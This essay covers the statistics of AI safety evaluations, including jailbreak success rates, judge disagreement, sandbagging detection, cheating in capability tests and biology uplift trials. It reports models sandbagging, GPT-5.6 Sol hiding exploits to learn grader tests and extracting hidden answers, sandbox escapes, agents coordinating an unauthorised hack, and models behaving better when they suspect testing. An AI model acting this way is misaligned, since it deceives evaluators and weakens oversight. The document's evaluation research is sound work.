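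When two judges give different scores, the best way to find out why is to save the responses, have people label each one under every criterion in dispute, and compare each judge with the labels for its own criterion. If both judges match their labels, the gap between their scores comes from the criteria. A judge that doesn't match its labels is making mistakes. If labellers can't agree under a single written criterion, that criterion is probably unclear.

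Having several judges vote is no substitute for this. "A Coin Flip for Safety" found that judges were nearly unanimous on some types of request and still consistently disagreed with the human labels. Judges may share a weakness, such as reacting to sinister wording, and then their agreement only makes the mistake look more credible.

Evaluators can make disagreements about the threshold easier to separate from disagreements about the marking by recording what a response contains before deciding whether it is a violation. In the MLCommons benchmark, judges rate each response from 0 to 2 for *legitimization* (how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable) and from 0 to 2 for *enablement* (how much practical help it gives). A separate document states which combinations count as violations for each type of harm. A response that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it might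 score 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement. Someone who thinks that 2 should be a 1 is disputing the marking, but a change to the threshold only requires recalculating the results, without marking the responses again. Maple and colleagues caution that this method makes disagreements easier to see but doesn't by itself make the judges more reliable.

This distinction resolves some of the disagreements over the eight attacks and leaves others open. Phrase matching applied its rule correctly when it passed the translation responses, but the rule was a poor measure of useful help. The classifier's score of zero for DeepInception could come from a criterion that excludes fiction or from a failure to recognise harmful content inside a story. People would have to read and label those 150 cases to find out.

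## How many attempts and how reliable a success

Two evaluators can accept all of the same judge's verdicts and still report very different results if one counts attempts and the other counts requests. In the five-part example, one of ten attempts succeeded under StrongREJECT's marking rules, so the attack success rate per attempt is 10%. But if a request counts as broken when any attempt on it works, the rate for this request is 100%.

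Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate is 10%, a second tester who made ten more attempts would have a 35% chance of getting no successes, and would then report that the safeguard held.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *K* times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

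$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and about 98% for 400. The chance rises because there are more attempts, while the attack's success rate per attempt stays the same.

The formula applies to one request at a time. Suppose an attack works on 20% of single attempts across 100 requests. It may work every time on 20 of them and never on the other 80, in which case extra attempts add nothing. Or each attempt may have a 20% chance of working on any request, in which case 49 attempts per request will break practically all of them. An evaluator who puts the average rate into the formula will overstate how many requests repeated attempts can break whenever requests differ in difficulty.

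Chouldechova and colleagues found a shift between these two patterns when they collected repeated responses from Llama 2 models to 100 harmful requests. They varied settings such as the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. A higher temperature made success less likely on many requests, but on others it raised the chance from practically zero to slightly above, which is enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

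### Any attempt or every attempt

An evaluator can also require success on every attempt, which has probability *p* to the power *K*. For ten attempts, the two rules give these results:

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 65% | practically 0 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | practically 100% | 35% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 90% |

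Counting success on any attempt is appropriate when the attacker can retry unnoticed, for example by running an open-weight model at home, and can recognise a correct answer. An attacker can test whether a software exploit works in seconds, but someone with ten different laboratory procedures, one of them correct, may have no safe way to tell which.

The "every attempt" criterion suits an agent whose errors are costly, such as one that makes payments for a company. An agent that is right 90% of the time completes ten payments without a mistake only about one time in three. The criterion also suits some attackers, because an intruder on a closely monitored network may not get a second try. V³AST-Bench applies "every attempt" to its harmless tasks and "any attempt" to compromised runs.

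Many attackers fall between these cases, because a company that hosts a model can ban them. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure carries a 5% chance of a permanent ban. With *b* for the chance of a ban, the chance of succeeding before being banned is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,b} = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 17\%$$

Without bans, the same attacker would eventually succeed. The best-of-400 score for this attack would be 98%, which is a reasonable measure of the risk for an open-weight model but greatly overstates it for the hosted one.

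### Asking the same question again

In the study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival called GCG, the study's attack left the request unchanged and varied only the model's settings. It generated eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG produced one response per request, using a suffix refined over 500 steps. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that would also give GCG 392 tries, using suffixes from intermediate steps of the refinement.

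They also tested how often repeating a request succeeds without a jailbreak. They took the 160 requests from the study of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a very high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The original study, which allowed its jailbreaks about 50 tries each, had reported 88% for the best method on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the difference between 83% and 88% means little. Many of the 160 requests also break no policy, so the 83% is a poor measure of harm. The result still seriously weakens claims that a sophisticated jailbreak works, because most of the 17 methods had a lower success rate than repeating the unaltered request.

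Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with more clearly harmful requests and an ordinary temperature, the default in the software they used. When they sent 50 requests to Llama 2 7B once each, none succeeded under any of their three scoring methods. They then took 100 responses to each request:

| Scoring method | Requests with a success in 100 responses |
|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 100% |
| Classifier | 80% |
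| StrongREJECT rubric | 50% |
| Informal reading by one author | about 42% |

Some of the responses behind the 100% were incoherent. The 50% is more worrying. If all the requests were equally difficult, a success rate of 0.7% per response would produce it. At that rate, an evaluator who sent each of the 50 requests once would see no successes about 70% of the time, so finding none in the single-response test was weak evidence of safety.

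Nguyen and colleagues suspect that safety training makes harmful answers rare instead of removing the ability to give them. But more sampling may also produce more nonsense, some of which the judge mistakes for harmful answers. The author read the answers and found harmful ones for nearly as many requests as the rubric scores indicated. This suggests that nonsense isn't the whole explanation, but one person's informal judgement can't settle the matter. The model is also small and dates from 2023.

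### More attempts, more false positives

The same formula applies to a judge's mistakes. If its errors are independent and *f* is its false positive rate, the chance that it records a false success for a request is 1 − (1 − *f*)^K:

| False positive rate per response | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39.5% | 98% |
| 5.8% | 45% | 95% | practically 100% |

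The last row uses the rate that Mu measured for JADES, the most accurate of six judges. To keep false successes below 1% of requests with 50 attempts each, a judge could mistake only about one failed response in 5,000 for a success.

Real errors are probably not independent, because a judge that misclassifies one response to a request is likely to misclassify similar ones. Errors may therefore cluster on a few requests, which would make the totals lower than in the table. Evaluators can avoid most of the problem by having people read the flagged responses. This usually takes far less work than labelling every attempt, because a request counts as broken as soon as a reader confirms one flagged response.

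### Comparing attacks at equal budgets

Changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, a nested-fiction attack, with rewriting on the Vicuna model. They first allowed DeepInception one response per request and rewriting five separate searches of up to five rounds each. They then limited both to at most five responses.

| Attack | Original budgets | At most five responses each |
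|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 32% | 66% |
| Rewriting | 64% | 16% |

The rewriting method had fewer starting points as well as fewer attempts, so the smaller number of responses may not explain its whole decline. DeepInception's gain is easier to interpret. If every request had a 32% chance of success per attempt, five attempts would break about 85% of the requests, but they broke 66%. A shortfall would be expected if some requests were much harder than others, though with only 50 requests, chance could also explain part of it.

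Nguyen and colleagues want researchers to compare attacks at equal budgets and, where possible, to report success at several budgets. They also want the baseline to match, so an attack that gets five responses should be compared with the unaltered request sent five times. This would show how much of a score comes from the attack and how much from repeated attempts.

Attacks allowed the same number of responses can still require different amounts of computation. In the main experiment, GCG used one final response per request but needed 250 rounds of computation to construct each suffix. Other attacks call a second model to write or judge their prompts. The right limit depends on what is scarce for the attacker, which may be attempts before a ban for a hosted model and is computing time for a model on the attacker's own machine.

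### Token budgets in capability tests

An agent in a capability test can use extra resources on one long attempt or on several short ones. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens or turns to control costs, and until late 2025 the cap rarely mattered much, because models got stuck early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 and based on joint work with Irregular, reports that recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

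The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a little over five points per doubling, so the next five points would take another 50 million tokens. A developer with a threshold at 20% would reach opposite verdicts at the two budgets.

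The same 50 million tokens would be enough for 25 short attempts. If the model had a 5% chance on each task, 25 independent attempts would give it a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% from one long run. But the 5% could also mean that it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest, in which case repetition wouldn't help. Some tasks need a long run. In AISI's July 2026 follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the 32-step attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

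Individual runs averaged about $10 at AISI's 50-million-token limit, and none cost as much as $60. The expense comes from repeating many tasks many times. Irregular suggests reporting *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It falls at first as larger budgets allow more successes, then rises as runs that have already gone wrong use up tokens. The budget where it is lowest is a sensible choice for an evaluator with limited money, and the cost per success at that point indicates what an attack might cost a criminal. That budget doesn't mark the limit of the model's ability, though, and a state that wants one particular target may be willing to pay more.

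Larger token budgets don't help on every task. AISI found gains on software engineering, mathematics and academic questions as well as cyber tasks, but on a health benchmark every model levelled off within its usual budget. The gains seem to be largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Evaluators of biological planning therefore can't assume that ten times the tokens would reveal much more capability.

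### 50% and 80% time horizons

METR's *time horizon* builds the required reliability into the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people do a set of software tasks so that METR can estimate how long each one takes. The model usually attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time:

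$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t / T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

*T*₅₀, the 50% horizon, is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 80%.

The required success rate makes a large difference. On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Extrapolating its curve gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but such an extrapolation is unreliable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

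In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph requiring only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. He is right about an agent that has to work unsupervised. But a 50% threshold may be too strict for an attacker who can retry and check the results, since a model that succeeds one time in ten on a longer task could still be very useful.

In METR's results, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks near its 50% horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who counted any success would score it at about 67%, and one who required success every time would score it at about 33%. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts per task would have given scores of about 98% and 2%. Retrying helped GPT-5 on some tasks, but far less than it would have if the attempts had been independent.

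The horizon estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, the figure for Opus 4.5 rose by 11% and that for GPT-5 by 55%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

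In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon measurements and warned that its tasks couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the model's horizon at 80% success was about 4 hours. An 80% threshold can therefore remain informative when the tasks are too short to measure a model's horizon at 50%. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

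Horizons also depend on the token budget. In its July study, AISI estimated that the latest models had an 80% horizon on cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The 14-hour figure needs some caution. When AISI described the suite in May, its longest task took people 12 hours, so the estimate extrapolates beyond the data unless AISI has since added longer tasks.

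A single threshold can also hide progress above or below it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. All four figures are below 50%, so an evaluator who checked only whether agents succeeded at least half the time would have recorded no change.

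### What zero successes show

Evaluators often report that no attempt succeeded. Suppose the true success rate is *p* and all *n* independent attempts fail. The probability of that is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, and the largest *p* that would still produce it 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound. Solving for *p* gives a simple approximation:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

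If every attempt fails, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. With 60 failed attempts, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 5%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 failed attempts. The approximation is too high for very small tests, giving 30% for ten attempts when the exact figure is 26%.

The bound also applies to the failure rate when every attempt succeeds. An agent that completes 60 out of 60 tasks may still fail up to 5% of the time. Showing that it succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 consecutive successes, which helps explain why a 99% horizon would be so hard to measure.

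A developer facing persistent attackers needs a far larger test. If all 60 attempts in a test fail, the true success rate could still be 5% per attempt, and an attacker who also makes 60 attempts would then have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. To show with 95% confidence that someone making 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, the developer must show that the rate per attempt is below about 0.05%, which takes nearly 6,000 attempts without a success.

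The test attempts also have to resemble a real attacker's. Sixty failures on 60 different requests put an upper bound on the average success rate, but one of the requests might still be easy to break. The testers' skill matters too. The public bounty programme for Claude Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. That would put the upper bound at 0.003% per attempt if the attempts were independent and equally good, but testers learn from their failures and a few are much better than the rest.

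## How to score refusals, cheating and deliberate underperformance

A long run of failures puts an upper bound on a model's likely success rate only if the failures reflect what the model can do. A model may also fail a capability test because it refused, because the evaluators gave it poor instructions or too little time, or because it underperformed on purpose. Cheating creates the opposite problem, since the model gets the right result without showing the skill the test was meant to measure.

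### Refusals and weak elicitation

An evaluator who counts refusals as failures in a capability test is partly measuring the model's willingness to answer. In the five-part example, the partial answer scores 0.6 and the other nine attempts score 0, so the average is 0.06. A helpful-only model that gave the same partial answer every time would average 0.6. In a test with many questions, excluding refused questions doesn't solve the problem, because a model is likely to refuse the most dangerous questions and answer the rest.

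Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how refusals can hide a capability. The company compared snapshots, which are copies of the model saved during training, and looked for tasks on which a later snapshot did clearly worse than an earlier one. It found eight such tasks among about 200, and three of them concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Scores on those three had dropped because the later, safety-trained snapshots often refused. The helpful-only snapshot didn't refuse and scored highly. An evaluator who had tested only the safety-trained model would have underestimated its capability on all three tasks.

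For its final assessment, Anthropic collected scores from every snapshot, and many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. This is cautious, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate what the model can do. Anthropic has kept using helpful-only models since. In September 2026, it reported that a helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 5.5 ran a simulated influence campaign better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

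Removing refusals doesn't ensure good *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and time. The best settings aren't always obvious. On BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that require web searches, Opus 4.6 did better with its adaptive thinking mode switched off. Raising its token limit from 1 million to 10 million also helped on the hardest questions, but a larger limit didn't help the older Sonnet 4.5.

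Sometimes elicitation fails and the evaluator has no remedy. Anthropic tried to test whether Opus 4.6 could take harmful actions rarely enough to escape notice before release. The company found the model "clearly under-elicited", lost confidence in the results and had no other test ready. A low score from such a test should count as no result.

### Deliberate underperformance

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance that conceals what a model can do. A model might sandbag to avoid extra safeguards or because a dishonest developer trained it to.

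To check Opus 4.6 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 1,000 transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests. A researcher reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit sandbagging. Scores fell on eight tasks, and the drops on two weapons-related ones had no clear explanation, though a brief investigation suggested harmless variation. Anthropic accepts that such a check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentions in its reasoning.

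The company also tried suppressing the internal signals that it associates with refusal and with recognising a test. If the model had been holding back for either reason, its scores should have risen, but they didn't change significantly on two sets of biology questions. This is only mildly reassuring, because the questions came from a general biology benchmark rather than the dangerous-capability tests, and in a separate test, suppressing one of these signals reduced the model's unspoken awareness of being tested without eliminating it.

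Another check is whether a model scores below chance, which neuropsychologists use to detect patients who fake memory problems. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right by guessing. Someone who gets only 10 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models instructed to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always chooses the second option will score about 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread, so this check will miss it.

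*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well evaluators can detect deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two without training the models. It found one, missed the other and wrongly flagged the three others. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

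Recovering the hidden ability was much easier than detecting the sandbagging. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a rise didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

An evaluator of dangerous capabilities can often leave open whether a model underperformed deliberately (sandbagging). Suppose brief training raises a model's score from 40% to 70%. Anyone who can train the model in the same way can get the 70%, whether the original score was low because of sandbagging or poor elicitation, so the higher score is safer to compare with the threshold. Whether the model was sandbagging still matters to a developer deciding how far to trust it with other work.

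This remedy needs a correct answer to train on, and training on different tasks didn't work. Taylor and colleagues used tests with clear right answers and models built from a single Llama model. They also warn that a model trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore than one that underperforms on its own.

A recent case shows how hard it is to tell from scores alone whether a model underperformed deliberately. thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on some of OpenAI's biology tests while showing more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. thezvi's best guess is that the model noticed the tests and was less inclined to do well. That is possible, but the evaluators used different tests, and a small decline could also be chance.

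### Three ways to count cheating

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It reported in a June 2025 post that recent leading models were doing this on its tasks.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks. It solves four properly, gets a passing result on three by cheating, and fails three.

| Treatment of the three cheating attempts | Score | Question it answers |
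|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 4 of 10 = 40% | How often did the model solve the task as intended? |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10 = 70% | How often did it get a passing result by any route? |
| Discard | 4 of 7 = 57% | How often did it succeed when it didn't cheat? |

Evaluators usually want to know what share of the ten tasks the model could solve if it couldn't cheat. If the three failures would still be failures, the answer is between 40% and 70%, because the model might have properly solved anywhere from none to all of the three tasks on which it cheated.

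If a model solves four of ten tasks, fails three and cheats on three, discarding the cheating attempts gives a score of 57%. This amounts to assuming that the model would have solved the same share of the discarded tasks without cheating. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, those are probably the hardest tasks, and it might have solved none of them, in which case the right score would be 40%. More cheating can even raise the score. If the model had also cheated on the three tasks it failed, discarding every cheating attempt would give a score of 100%.

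### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent setup. In some tasks, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

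METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos by the first figure. By the last figure, Sol could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

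Each interval reflects only the uncertainty that remains after METR has chosen a rule, and the interval for the first rule excludes the estimates from the other two. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" couldn't tell how much the result depended on the choice of rule.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. This leaves the fitted curve poorly constrained for long tasks, which helps explain the upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

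The 11.3-hour estimate looks more reasonable, but its accuracy depends on how well METR detected the cheating. Any cheating METR missed would have counted as success and made the estimate too high. If Sol could have solved some tasks without cheating, counting its cheating as failure made the estimate too low. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have got a different figure from the same model.

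METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

That was a sensible judgement, but the evidence was weaker than a direct measurement. A trend can't show whether a particular model is an exception to it, and OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores for its own model. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on its confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, one level below Critical, which is at least consistent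 with METR's view.

### Closing the loophole and running again

An evaluator can avoid choosing among the three figures by fixing the fault and rerunning the affected tasks. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.6 on a version of BrowseComp in which one agent delegates searches to others. After publishing the score, the company ran an improved cheating detector, which flagged 11 questions that the model had answered by unintended means. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaked answers and reran those questions, and the model got 8 of the 11 right.

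The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have reduced it to about 85.9%, because eight questions the model could answer would have counted as failures. Anthropic used this stricter rule for its single-agent score, where the detector flagged three answers and the company marked them wrong without a rerun. The two published scores therefore follow different rules, but this hardly matters when less than 1% of the questions are affected.

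The result doesn't show that Sol could have solved most of its tasks honestly. An agent may come across a leaked answer during an ordinary web search, even on a question it could have answered anyway. Extracting hidden source code takes more effort, and a model may be more likely to try it when it can't do the task.

Reruns also cost money, especially on long tasks, and the model may find another loophole. A clear instruction may prevent some cheating more cheaply. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety says that guardrails such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. The evaluator then gets more usable attempts, but the cheating rate no longer measures how often the model cheats without that instruction.

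### When cheating shows a dangerous skill

The argument for METR's standard rule is that a forbidden solution isn't evidence of the intended skill. When Sol extracted the answer, it didn't show that it could write the program. The objection is that some forbidden routes require a skill that evaluators should worry about. Getting exploits past a grader to find out how it works is a form of hacking, and a zero on the programming task doesn't record it.

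Whether an exploit counts as a failure depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. If evaluators want to know whether a model can automate software research, they should count the exploit as a failure. If they want to know whether it can break into computer systems, the same exploit may be the most alarming result of the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an extreme case, in which OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. An evaluator who recorded only that the agents had broken the exercise's rules would have missed the most important evidence about their cyber capabilities.

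Plenty of cheating takes little skill. IT Brew mentions an agent that might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. Evaluators therefore need to record how the model cheated and what that required, and score the cheating separately from the intended task.

Some tests now measure forbidden behaviour directly. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to contain a model's actions. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

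The rates vary with the test. Claude Opus 5.5 broke out in 3.3% of Anthropic's scenarios. It cheated in 4.1% of cases in a test by the security company Gray Swan, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. It had an 11% chance of cheating on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench. Differences between models can be much larger. Gray Swan reported rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

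A model with a low rate seldom took the forbidden route in the test, but it may still be able to take it. Mythos 5.2 is better at finding software flaws than its predecessors, so its low escape rate is unlikely to reflect a lack of skill. It also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

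A model's silence about being tested is also ambiguous. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly, because this meant OpenAI's monitoring could catch and report the behaviour. METR says it could become more concerned if later models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection.

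## Whether proxy tests predict the real outcome

A model may try its best on a test, without cheating, and the result may still mean little, because the evaluator has measured a proxy. As Barnett and Thiergart argue, a fail is reassuring only if harm requires the tested skill, and a pass is alarming only if the skill is close to sufficient for harm. (Here a model passes by doing the task, as in an ordinary exam.)

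### How far a result should move an estimate

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it could give a novice serious help with a weapon. A dangerous model would pass a certain exam 95% of the time, and a safe one would pass it half the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous, and 190 of those would pass. Of the 800 safe models, 400 would pass. Dangerous models would therefore account for 190 of the 590 passes, or 32%, but only 10 of the 410 fails, or about 2%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the same answer:

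$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.20}{0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.50 \times 0.80} \approx 0.32$$

A fail on this exam cuts the estimated danger to about a tenth of its starting value, while a pass raises it by little more than half. Other tests would move the same 20% estimate differently:

| Kind of test | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Danger after a pass | Danger after a fail |
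|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary skill, fairly common | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| Necessary skill, nearly sufficient | 95% | 5% | 83% | 1% |
| Skill that an attacker can do without | 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| Saturated test | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, safe models pass as often as dangerous ones, so the result of a saturated test doesn't change the probability that a model is dangerous. Nearly every new model can answer the questions, including models that couldn't help anyone in a laboratory, even if the questions are still hard for people.

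Passing several tests is stronger evidence than passing one, but only if the tests measure different things. If a model passed three independent exams like the one in the first row, the estimate would rise to 63%. If all three tested the same textbook knowledge, it would stay close to 32%.

In the five-part example, even a fully correct answer would be a proxy, because somebody would still have to carry out the instructions. Evaluators can count how many models give such an answer, but not how many of those models would lead to a real weapon, so the pass rates for "dangerous" and "safe" models are guesses. Researchers can improve on these guesses by making the proxy more like the real outcome, or by studying fields where they can observe the real outcome.

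### Written tests in biology

The cheapest biology tests are written questions. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed biological testing at eight AI companies for Epoch AI. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Apart from these three companies and Meta, Ho and Berg could find no biological evaluations from the remaining four.

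Three public sets of questions were the most common, and they differ in how close they come to laboratory work:

- The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) asks about generally hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg think many of its questions resemble a science quiz, possibly because its designers wanted it for research on making models forget such knowledge.
- LAB-Bench tests skills that a biology research assistant needs. In one part, the model has to find an error that the designers put into a published protocol. A real attacker could simply look up the correct version.
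- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks for help with laboratory problems that depend on practical experience. Its designers wanted questions whose answers aren't on the internet, and even expert virologists with web access got most questions in their own specialities wrong.

By mid-2025, models had largely saturated the first two. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative and take seriously that models had beaten experts on it, but they would not infer uplift from written questions. They argue that a low score is a good sign but that a high one is "highly ambiguous".

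Some sceptics think such tests leave out the hardest part of making a weapon, because much laboratory skill is physical and learned by practice. An attacker also needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention. Ho and Berg accept both points but think the importance of physical skill may be overstated, since virologists don't seem to rank it far above the other obstacles. The need for a laboratory matters less for an attacker who already works in one.

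### The acquisition trial for Claude Opus 4

A planning trial comes closer to the real outcome than an exam does, because people use the model on a long task. In 2025, Anthropic ran a planning trial for Claude Opus 4 on acquiring a biological weapon. It was a written exercise that measured uplift against people who had only the internet, who scored 25% on average. Anthropic set fivefold uplift as the level that would mean significant additional risk.

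Ho and Berg point out that five times 25% is 125%. If scores couldn't go above 100%, the largest measurable uplift was fourfold, and no model could have reached the threshold, however dangerous it was. The threshold might make sense if the scale went higher, but Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores or the marking scheme. Keeping the marking scheme secret may be justified, since publishing it could help an attacker, but it is hard to see how publishing the maximum score could.

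In any trial that reports uplift as a ratio, a high baseline can make a threshold unreachable, because the highest possible ratio is 1 divided by the baseline. A developer should check for this before the trial, or state the threshold as a score.

Anthropic acknowledged that it wasn't sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. Ho and Berg concluded that existing tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still considered Anthropic largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger.

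### A randomised trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people do the physical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

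Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless and the tasks were separate, so completing all five produced nothing dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

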